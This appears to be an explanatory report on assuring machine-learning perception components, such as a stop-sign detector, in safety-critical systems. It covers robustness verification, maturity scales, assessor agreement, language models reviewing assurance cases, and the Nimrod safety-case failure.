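Research on actual controllers gives mixed results. Schreier and colleagues cite a lane-keeping study that found recorded data unsuitable for safety tests of steering, but a later replication with better methods found a closer relationship between results on recorded data and driving performance. Studies in two driving simulators found little or no correlation between a controller's accuracy on recorded data and how well it drove. A controller's rating therefore needs evidence from tests in which it drives,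 at least in simulation.

Liao and colleagues also worked with SparseDrive, a model that turns sensor data into a planned path. They changed its training to emphasise the near side of each object. The collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but the standard detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%. An engineer choosing by detection score would have picked the version with more collisions. However, the test used recorded drives, so the planned paths could not affect later sensor data or how other drivers reacted.

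### Handing over the assumptions

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, offers suppliers a compromise called a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about the future vehicle and its safety requirements, develops the component to suit them, and gives the carmaker a list. The carmaker checks each assumption against the real vehicle and resolves any mismatch. For the stop-sign detector, part of an invented list might look like this:

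| Supplier's assumption | What the carmaker finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The car travels at up to 50 km/h | The same limit | The carmaker can accept this assumption |
| The camera is 1.4 metres above the road | It is 2.2 metres up, in a van | The detector needs new tests from that height |
| The object database keeps a sign through five missed frames | It drops the sign after two | The carmaker changes the database, or the supplier shows that longer runs of misses are rare enough |

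This makes much of the supplier's evidence reusable in other systems without implying that the detector is safe in all of them. NASA's current standard divides the work similarly between a model's developers and its users. The main weakness is unwritten assumptions. For example, a detector might depend on how its training camera processed colour without the supplier knowing.

Kroll and colleagues describe a case in which evidence from one context misled people in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

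Contracts between components make assumptions easier to check. Each contract states what is guaranteed about a component's output, provided that its inputs meet stated conditions. Two components fit together if the guarantee of the first satisfies the conditions of the second. A guarantee of "misses at most 5% of frames" does not satisfy the condition "never misses more than five frames in a row", so comparing the contracts would expose the problem before anyone built the car. "Never" can rarely be guaranteed for a learned component, so its contract should state a probability and the conditions in which it holds. Salay and colleagues' argument has this form, since it holds only if the rest of the car works as designed.

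The car can also check some conditions as it drives. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes adjusting confidence in an automated parking system's detector according to current measurements of conditions such as fog, light and speed. The method covers only conditions that the team listed and the car can measure.

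### Placing the component's argument inside the system's

SACE, York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, starts with the system instead of the component. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an eight-stage iterative method that derives safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. The component's safety case, built with AMLAS, then fits into the system's safety case, as Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* explains.

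Suppose the system's safety case allows the car to miss one stop sign in 10,000, and the map lacks one in 100. If the car stops whenever either source reports a sign, it misses a sign only when both fail:

share of signs missed = share the map lacks × detector's miss rate on those signs

The detector is therefore allowed to miss at most one in 100 of the signs that the map lacks. Temporary and newly installed signs may be harder to recognise, so the supplier's overall miss rate does not show whether the detector meets this requirement. The carmaker has to collect images of such signs and test the detector on them. If the detector misses none of about 300 independent, representative signs, the carmaker can say with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement.

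If the company later moves into a city it has no map of, the detector has to meet the limit of one in 10,000 on its own. To support that claim with the same confidence, the company would have to test the detector on about 30,000 signs with no misses, even though the detector has not changed.

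## What does a robustness proof add to a score or an argument?

Tests can only sample the images a detector will meet. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that covers every image within a stated distance of a given one. Take an image x₀ whose correct label is y, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier h is locally robust at x₀, with radius ε, if:

h(x) = y for every image x in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε

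In an ordinary digital image, the smallest possible change in brightness is 1/255. If ε is 1/255, each value can rise one step, fall one step or stay the same. A colour image of only 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so even this radius allows about 3^3,072 images, far too many to test.

A robustness proof is evidence of reliability only if the classifier's label is also correct. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a classifier that labels every input "dog", which is perfectly robust but unreliable.

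### How a verifier finds a proof

Suppose a toy network has one input, x, which describes how much darker or lighter the image is and can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Two hidden units calculate a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). The output is the margin m = 1.5 − a − b, the score for "stop sign" minus the score for its closest rival. The label is safe as long as m stays above zero. A verifier, the program that looks for a proof, could proceed as follows:

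1. It bounds each unit separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so m is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This doesn't settle the question.
2. It replaces each unit with a straight line that is never below it: a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. The two lines always add up to 1, so m is at least 0.5, and the proof is complete.
3. If the lines had been too loose as well, it could have split the problem in two. When x is positive, b is zero, and when x is negative, a is zero. In both halves m is at least 0.5.

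In a real network, the verifier carries such bounds forward layer by layer and splits the problem wherever they are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors. But n units that might be on or off can produce up to 2^n cases, so a verifier may run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

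Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee instead. Engineers add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and take the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, the answer cannot change within the distance:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by less than half a brightness step. The formula is exact, but engineers have to estimate p from a sample, so they accept a small chance, such as 1 in 1,000, that the certificate is wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the majority answer, so a car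 would have to classify many noisy copies of every frame to use it. But smoothing works for very large networks, because engineers only need to run the network, not analyse its units.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives its results on five sets of image problems.

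| Network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object, 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters each | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

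The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since the largest network was the easiest here and the smallest ones left the most problems open. Difficulty depends largely on how far the pixels can change and on the calculations inside the network. The developers of α,β-CROWN also left out problems that simple methods could easily solve when they proposed the transformer set. Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the changes for VGG16, and some affected only a single pixel, so VGG16's perfect result doesn't mean that a network of this size can withstand large changes.

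The traffic-sign result is discouraging for the stop-sign detector. The best of the three classifiers classified 96% of German test signs correctly, but the tool could not prove robustness in any case and found counterexamples in 36. But the problems used only nine images, each at five radii. The networks also restrict most or all of their parameters to +1 or −1 to save computing power, which may make them unusually fragile.

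The YOLO result is more encouraging, but the tool proved a weaker property than a car would need. It requires only that at least one box still identify the same object with enough confidence, not that the box be in the right place. A detector could therefore satisfy this property and still break SR3, the AMLAS example's 1.2-metre limit on position errors.

Kaulen's problem set for the competition gives a better idea of the radii for which proofs are possible. It uses networks trained to be easy to certify, and α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

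| Small photographs and radius | Correct | Correct and proved robust | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training a network for certification can lower its accuracy. The network trained for a radius of 8/255, a change of about 3% in brightness, got only 57% of the images right. A stop-sign detector with that accuracy would be useless even with a certificate. At 2/255, the wider network was slightly more accurate than the standard one, but the tool proved fewer of the wider network's answers robust because it ran out of time more often.

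Some problems use physical changes instead of arbitrary pixel changes. In one set, an indoor robot's camera moves or turns slightly, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases. But the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Verifiers can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. Most of these errors came from one tool, which had a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. False proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers usually discover one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, although on another set of image problems it had proved 35 to the winner's 127. These proofs may be correct, but the α,β-CROWN team had left out the transformer images with easily found counterexamples, so this test was a poor check on false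 proofs. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers, and its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. A safety case that relies on a proof should therefore include evidence about the verifier, such as agreement between two independent tools. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### How much fog can the detector stand?

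Fog changes an image far more than any radius in the table, but in a much simpler way. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, represent it with a formula for each pixel:

new value = (1 − ε) × old value + ε × fog colour

Here ε is the density of the fog. At 0 the image is unchanged, and at 1 it is a uniform block of colour. White fog at 0.5 raises a black pixel halfway to white, about 128 brightness steps. A certificate with a radius of 8/255 would cover a black pixel only up to a fog level of about 0.03. But ε alone determines how the whole image changes, so the verifier has to check a line of images instead of a region with thousands of dimensions.

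To do this, Paterson, Wu and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to search for a fog level between 0 and a limit p at which the network scores some wrong label at least as high as the correct one. If no such level exists, the network is robust to every level up to p. DeepCert then raises or lowers p, halving the interval each time, until it has located the point of failure closely enough. Ordinary testing can narrow the interval in the same way, but it checks only one fog level at a time and could miss a failure at a lower one.

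They applied the proof to two small networks and 30 images of one type of speed-limit sign. In all 30 cases, testing had found the same failure point as the proof, so the proof added certainty about the levels in between but did not change any of the numbers. The table gives three of the images.

| Image | Smallest harmful pixel change, network A | Network B | Smallest harmful fog level, network A | Network B |
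|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |

On the first two images, network B withstands larger pixel changes but less fog, so an engineer who chose the network with the larger pixel radius would pick the worse one for fog.

In the AMLAS example, the detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5, an invented figure. To use it, the team has to convert the fog expected on the road to the same scale. A rough conversion is possible if contrast fades exponentially with distance and "visibility" means the distance at which 5% of it remains:

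fog level = 1 − 0.05^(distance to sign ÷ visibility)

| Visibility | Sign 80 m away | Sign 50 m away | Sign 30 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 500 m | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

SR1 requires the detector to find signs within 80 metres, so a limit of 0.5 is enough only when visibility is above about 350 metres. In thicker fog the car would have to slow down enough to stop after a later detection, or not drive at all. The same fog can be within the limit for a near sign and beyond it for a distant one, so the team can't simply compare 0.5 with "normal fog".

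The figure of 0.5 is also an average. It marks where the detector's mean average precision falls below 0.90, and some signs will fail earlier. In the DeepCert table, the failure points range from 0.225 to 0.830. A proof that no sign in the set fails could hold only up to the lowest failure point in that set.

### Where the proof goes

In the version of PCMM rewritten for the stop-sign detector, proofs would mainly affect the uncertainty and sensitivity element. They could help raise it to the top level, but a proof about fog would not be enough, because fog is only one of six conditions that the AMLAS example lists as affecting the detector. Knowing the effect of one condition in six counts as knowing "few" in the wording of NASA's 2016 standard. To reach the top level, the team would also have to check whether the detector's stated confidence is reliable.

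PCMM does not assess adequacy, so a counterexample showing that the detector fails in light fog could raise the maturity level as much as a proof of robustness.

In an AMLAS safety case, a proof supports one claim at stage 5, and Paterson and colleagues' argument pattern leaves two others for the team to argue. For the fog example, they might read:

- Claim supported by the proof: no fog level up to the stated limit makes the detector miss a sign in the verification images.
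- Claim still to argue: this property captures what the safety requirement is meant to achieve on the road.
- Claim still to argue: the mathematical model that the verifier analysed is close enough to the real detector and its environment.

The first remaining claim is doubtful if the proof covers only the label, since the car also needs the sign's position. The second is doubtful for two reasons. DeepCert's formula spreads fog evenly over the image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The network converted for the car's computer also differs from the one the proof covers, so the team should repeat the proof on the converted version. Even then, small rounding differences between computers can change the answer when two scores are almost equal.

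Of the six failures that an assurance method should reveal, a proof directly addresses only errors on untested inputs, and only for the changes included in its formula. To find a failure on a faded sign at dusk, the team must include fading and darkening together. A proof cannot reveal that the specified 30 metres should have been 50, that the data contain no snow, or that the object database discards the sign. It also cannot cover a new sign design that nobody included. A proof can even be about the wrong property, as a certificate for pixel changes would be if the real danger were fog.

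### From local robustness to a failure rate

A certificate applies to one image, whereas a safety case usually needs a failure rate for all the images the car will meet. Dong and colleagues connect the two in four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs in real use will fall into each cell.
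3. Estimate what share of each cell the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results.

failure rate = Σ (frequency of cell i × share of cell i that the model gets wrong)

Suppose the stop-sign detector's cells fall into three groups. Clear days make up 90% of use and have an error rate of 0.1%, dusk makes up 9% and has an error rate of 1%, and fog makes up 1% and has an error rate of 20%. The overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.38%. Fog accounts for more than half of it, although it makes up only 1% of use.

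Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average error over the cells was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how common its inputs were raised the average to 0.49%, because the model made its mistakes where inputs were most common. Their upper limit at 97.5% confidence, also 0.49%, looks too low. Their formula and published variance give about 0.9%, unless the "variance" is a standard deviation.

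Photographs have too many cells to check, so the team compressed the images, estimated how common each type was, and sampled cells around existing images. They estimated the errors in each cell by random sampling, although the method also allows proofs. If a proof covers only part of a cell, the cautious choice is to count the rest as errors. With thousands of pixel values, this makes most proofs useless, because a proof that covers 99% of a cell's width in each of 3,072 dimensions covers about one part in 25 trillion of its volume.

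The estimate also depends on the data. If the collected images include no snow, snow gets almost no weight. In the version that checks every cell, a cell without data has no known label, so the method treats the model's most common output there as correct. A model that is consistently wrong in such a cell would appear reliable.

Still, combining robustness with frequency can prevent a bad choice of model. Dong and colleagues trained a detector for a small ground robot to recognise five signs, including stop signs, then trained a second version to resist deliberately harmful pixel changes. The second version's mean average precision was about 0.81, down from 0.98 for the first, and their reliability estimates indicated that this loss could outweigh the gain in robustness.

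## Do different assessors reach the same verdict?

Two people who check the same mathematical proof should get the same answer. Maturity levels and safety case reviews depend more on judgement, so assessors may reach different verdicts on the same stop-sign detector. Graydon notes in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that assessors who report similar values may be right or wrong, but if their values differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong.

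### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two assessors independently give each of 100 detectors a level for validation, with these invented results:

| | B gives level 1 | B gives level 2 | B gives level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives level 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| A gives level 2 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| A gives level 3 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The assessors agree on 20 + 25 + 25 = 70 detectors, but luck would produce some of this agreement. If both handed out levels at random in the same proportions, they would both give level 1 to 9% of detectors (0.3 × 0.3), level 2 to 16% and level 3 to 9%, and so agree on 34%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

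κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) lists several rules of thumb for the values in between. In a common one, Landis and Koch call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though they concede that the boundaries are arbitrary.

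Kappa can be low even when assessors nearly always agree. Suppose both give level 3 to the same 94 of the 100 detectors, and each gives level 2 to a different three of the other six and level 3 to the rest. They agree on 94% of the detectors, but they would also agree on about 94% by chance, so kappa is roughly zero. This is a fair result, because they never agree on which detectors are weaker.

In ordinary kappa, a disagreement between levels 1 and 3 also counts the same as one between levels 1 and 2. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With half credit for levels one step apart, kappa for the table above rises from 0.55 to 0.64.

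### The SPICE trials

In the 1990s, the SPICE project ran trials of the drafts that became ISO/IEC 15504, a standard for grading software processes. El Emam and Birk later compared grades under this standard with project results. In the trials, assessors rated each practice as not, partially, largely or fully adequate. *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, describes a 1996 assessment at a UK aircraft company, in a department that wrote software for testing avionics on the ground.

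The assessment covered 15 processes, such as software design and quality assurance. Some processes took place on more than one project, so there were 21 process instances to rate. For each one, an external assessor and a trained member of the company's staff interviewed the same person together. They took separate notes and chose their ratings before discussing them. El Emam and colleagues set moderate agreement, a kappa above 0.4, as the minimum.

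| Result | Number of processes |
|---|---|
| Perfect agreement | 4 |
| Met the benchmark without perfect agreement | 5 |
| Missed it, with one assessor consistently stricter | 3 |
| Missed it, with no consistent difference | 2 |
| Missed it despite 94% agreement, because nearly all the ratings were the same | 1 |

Either the internal or the external assessor could be the stricter one. For software maintenance, the internal assessor, the company's chief systems designer, gave much lower ratings than the external assessor, and their agreement was no better than chance. For quality assurance and for defining the company's standard process, one external assessor gave lower ratings than the internal ones. The internal assessor for quality assurance defended the higher rating by citing inside information, some of which the interviewees had not mentioned. El Emam and colleagues treat this as bias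 towards the company, but the insider may have been right. It would be just as hard to tell bias from better knowledge if a carmaker's own engineers graded its detector.

El Emam and colleagues tested whether kappa was significantly above the benchmark of 0.4. They had few ratings for most processes, so a process could miss the benchmark because there was too little data, not because agreement was poor.

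Merging points on the scale improved agreement for eight of the 11 processes where it was not already perfect. For five of them, agreement improved substantially with a two-point scale that combined "fully" with "largely" and "partially" with "not". The assessors could often tell adequate work from inadequate work on these processes but had trouble with finer distinctions. A two-point scale would make ratings more consistent but would hide real differences, such as whether a detector was tested in all the important conditions or only most of them.

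Merging did not help in a later trial at the French drug company Sanofi. *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports on two assessors who rated 40 process instances using a revised draft of the standard. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 for the five attributes they rated, and was 0.70 for the overall capability level.

These figures look better than the 1996 results, but they use weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, while the 1996 study used ordinary kappa. Both Sanofi assessors were also outsiders, which removed one source of disagreement. El Emam, Simon and colleagues (1998), in *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments*, add that the two had done assessments together before, so they may have shared habits that another pair would not.

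To show how much assessors typically agree, El Emam pooled 70 process instances from four SPICE studies in seven European organisations. A quarter had a kappa below about 0.44, half were below 0.62 and a quarter were above 0.78. These figures exclude one instance in which an assessor was extremely biased. Excluding it makes sense for describing normal assessments, but a carmaker that hires a single assessor cannot tell whether that assessor is similarly biased. The figures also only allow comparison with earlier assessments and do not show how much agreement a safety decision needs.

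The trials probably understate how much two complete assessments would differ, because the assessors heard the same interviews and saw the same documents. El Emam explains that separate interviews would have cost more, and that interviewees might have learned the "right" answers in the first round. Two firms assessing the same detector separately would choose their own questions, and perhaps only one would ask who labelled the images.

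### Why ratings differ

El Emam and colleagues give three possible reasons why assessors with the same evidence disagree. Each could affect the stop-sign detector:

- Their notes differ. One assessor records that the test images came from a different camera, and the other misses it.
- They cannot tell neighbouring levels apart. They agree on which conditions the team tested, but not on whether these are "some" or "all" of the important ones.
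- One is consistently stricter and reads every definition more narrowly.

An assessor's experience seems to affect their ratings, at least at first. El Emam and colleagues cite a study that found substantial differences between the ratings of assessors who had done at least one assessment and those who had only taken the training. Further assessments after the first made no substantial difference. At Sanofi, assessors who disagreed more about organisation-wide processes spent more time reaching a consensus, though there was no such relationship for processes within individual projects.

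None of these trials covered PCMM or NASA's credibility scales, so their kappas don't estimate agreement on either. But both show signs of the same problems. Sandia reorganised PCMM partly because assessments varied too much in approach and rigour, and NASA's assessors admitted that the telescope model's level 3 for validation was arguable. NASA later defined "few", "many" and "most" as percentages, which should help assessors choose between neighbouring levels. PCMM's fractional scores probably make exact agreement less likely, because they give assessors more grades to choose from.

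### Two reviewers, three safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, provides some evidence on whether assessors agree about safety cases. Two of the researchers independently read three real safety cases, marked every step they thought was faulty, and then met to decide which of their objections were sound. The table counts the flaws they accepted after discussion. The number that both had marked was calculated from the published totals.

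| Safety case | Marked by A | Marked by B | Marked by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| A Swiss store for radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Only eight of the 45 flaws were marked by both reviewers. This is partly because the first safety case repeated one faulty step 15 times. Reviewer B marked every instance, whereas reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. But counting the repeated step as one flaw hardly changes the overlap, which becomes five of 31.

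A typical flaw was evidence that did not support its claim. The first safety case included the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was about validity, and the others said only that someone had specified parts of the training. The equivalent for the stop-sign detector would be supporting "the detector works in fog" with a plan for fog tests instead of their results.

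The reviewers did agree on some important points. Both found the waste store's argument the most convincing, and both noticed that the airspace arguments did not cover the handover of aircraft to controllers in neighbouring regions. They agreed much less about language. In the first safety case, each marked two passages as ambiguous, but not the same two.

Since the reviewers accepted these flaws after discussion, most of their differences arose because one of them had overlooked a problem, not because they disagreed about it. Their results also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. With the repeated step counted once, reviewer A found 24 flaws, and reviewer B found five of them, or about a fifth. If B also found a fifth of all the flaws, B's total of 12 implies about 58 flaws, of which the two together missed nearly half. This estimate rests on only five shared flaws and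 assumes that every flaw was equally easy to spot, which is unlikely.

An experiment with planted flaws would give a better answer, because the organisers would know which flaws reviewers should find. Greenwell and colleagues planted none, and they used two reviewers to collect more flaws, not to measure agreement. The reviewers were also not experts in aviation or nuclear waste. The review at CERN cannot replace such an experiment, because the experts there worked from the safety case team's own list of doubts.

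Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, report that very little research has examined whether safety case methods work. They blame a shortage of public examples, restrictions on sharing data, and the time and money such studies need. These are good reasons, but the lack of evidence leaves a regulator with little basis for deciding how many reviewers a safety case needs.

Software that checks logic would not have solved the problem. Graydon notes that none of the seven kinds of flaw in the three safety cases was purely a matter of logical form. In Graydon's example, a program is given the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. It correctly deduces that the Desert Bank is next to a river, but a person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings. Similarly, in a detector's safety case, "detects the sign" could mean getting one frame right in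 the test report and getting ten frames right in the braking design.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can respond to the meaning of an argument as well as its form, which makes them more promising reviewers. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four published assurance cases, including those for a drug infusion pump and part of Baidu's self-driving software. Each model reviewed every case against four criteria from the GSN standard, with three styles of instruction and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews.

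The models scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average scores were fairly similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they did not agree about individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, and got 12 values between −0.16 and 0.15, nine of them negative. These values are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem, because there were only four cases and most averages were near 3, which left little variation for the models to agree on. This kappa also treats scores one point apart the same as scores four points apart.

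One co-author rated all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, since there was no answer key. The co-author followed guidelines agreed with a colleague after both had rated a sample. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the two gave the same ratings, so readers cannot tell how far the results depend on who did the rating.

DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. With step-by-step instructions and a worked example, its reviews averaged 1.95 on a scale where 1 is best. They were more useful for checking structure (1.9) than for criticising the argument (3.0).

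The infusion pump's safety case also contained some real errors that Yu and colleagues could check. Several of its claims shared a label, and some had no support. In one review, GPT-4.1 listed all five duplicated labels. Gemini noticed two claims labelled G3 and reported that neither had support, although one did. All four models sometimes invented problems or missed unsupported claims, and Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to correct the models' reviews. A simple program could find duplicated labels more reliably, so the models' success at this is little evidence that they would notice if a detector's test images all came from clear days.

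The study's models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Current models are much more capable, so the study is weak evidence about what a language model could do now. The lack of an agreed standard for a good review is a more lasting problem. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) investigated whether there was "any science behind the buzz" about such uses and, according to Yu and colleagues, concluded that a definite answer needs more research.

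### One level apart, or different flaws

The SPICE assessors all answered the same question about each practice, so if two ratings differed, at least one was wrong. Safety case reviewers choose what to object to, so they can raise different objections and all be right. One reviewer of the stop-sign detector might say that the test signs do not resemble those in the city, and another that no claim covers signs the detector puts in the wrong place. The team should deal with both. If reviewers' objections overlap little, that is a reason to add more reviewers, preferably with different backgrounds, and to combine their lists.

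A second assessor of maturity levels is useful for a different reason, which is to show how much the level depends on who assigned it. Whether a one-level gap matters depends on the level the project needs. If one assessor gives the detector a 2 for validation and another gives it a 3, the carmaker can ignore the difference when it requires only level 2. When it requires level 3, the choice of assessor decides whether the detector passes, and the two should go back to their notes. They may find that one considers low sun an important condition and the other does not. The carmaker can settle that disagreement with evidence about the roads where the car will drive.

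Two reviewers of a safety case may also agree on every flaw but disagree about whether to accept the case, because only one of them considers a particular flaw serious. Greenwell and colleagues examined only the reasoning in the three safety cases, not whether the systems were safe, so their results do not show how often reviewers would disagree about accepting a case.

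## What happens when the score or the safety case becomes the goal?

Two assessors can agree on a detector's level and both be misled if its developers produced the evidence mainly to reach that level. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from a good result.

Suppose 100 suppliers make stop-sign detectors, and 40 of them carefully study how light and dirt affect the results. Before any customer asks for a report on these effects, 36 of the 40 have one, and so do six of the other 60. A carmaker that picks a supplier with a report has a 36 in 42 chance, or 86%, of getting a careful one. The carmaker then makes the report a condition of sale, and all 100 suppliers produce one. If the 60 only do the paperwork, the chance falls to 40%, the same as picking at random. If 20 of the 60 do the study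 properly, the chance is 60%. In that case, the requirement has improved the suppliers' work, but the report is less useful for choosing between them.

A team can raise a maturity level by doing the least work that meets the table's requirements. It might measure the effect of light by comparing noon with one o'clock, or choose friendly colleagues as peer reviewers. A team writing a safety case can start from the claim it needs and work backwards. If the detector fails in thick fog, the team can limit the claim to thin fog. This is reasonable if the car will stay off the road in thick fog, but misleading if the car has no way to measure how thick the fog is.

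### Sandia's unwritten pass mark

Hills and colleagues describe a "seemingly unwritten rule" that simulations for the nuclear weapons programme should reach level 2 on PCMM, Sandia's maturity scale. They reject the rule because results below level 2 often give decision makers very useful information. They write that PCMM's purpose is to provide information and not to make decisions.

The table may have encouraged the rule. The heading for level 2 referred to high-consequence uses, such as helping to qualify a weapon, and an analyst on an important project could easily take this as a requirement. In 2013 Hills and colleagues removed these descriptions and labelled the columns only as levels 0 to 3. They also dropped the word "maturity" because users felt that it implied a grade. These changes remove one source of misunderstanding, but a manager can still require a score of 2.

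Some teams at Sandia met several times to agree on the levels, while elsewhere a single analyst quickly filled in the table. One reaction was "this was a waste of my time, my customer trusts me". Hills and colleagues now want each assessment team to include an analyst, a customer, a code developer, an experimentalist and a PCMM specialist. If the members cannot agree, the results chart shows the lowest, middle and highest levels they gave, which makes it harder for one person to push a level up unnoticed.

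Four projects tried the new process, and the teams found it worthwhile. But customers were sometimes reluctant to say what level they needed and left the choice to the simulation experts, who could then set the target for their own work. The problems Hills and colleagues describe are haste, vague wording and misuse of the levels. These problems show how a target can form, but not how often people distort evidence to meet one.

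### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented failure of a safety case involves Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the most likely source of the fire was fuel that overflowed from a valve during refuelling, ran back along the fuselage and reached a hot-air pipe.

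The aircraft had a recent safety case, which took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third. The summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* records that the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

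The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, sets out what was wrong with it. The table gives four examples.

| Subject | In the safety case | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the affected bay | Systems to detect and suppress a fire | Neither existed there |
| The hot-air pipe | In use only while the engines started | Routinely in use throughout the flight |
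| Insulation | Pipes insulated, with cooler surfaces as a result | Gaps, bare sections and poor condition in places |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | One in a million flying hours | About 30 a year in 1988 |

Aircrew would have known when the pipe was in use, and maintenance staff would have known about the leaks. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had any part in the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). People could access the whole document from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

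BAE Systems' reports left 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company did not disclose the open hazards at the handover meetings in 2004. The customer signed off the work during a PowerPoint presentation.

Some of this was concealment, but much of it came from a sincere belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that proper work would have prevented the loss. His conclusion is convincing even allowing for hindsight, because earlier flights had already shown that fuel could escape from the valve and re-enter the fuselage further back.

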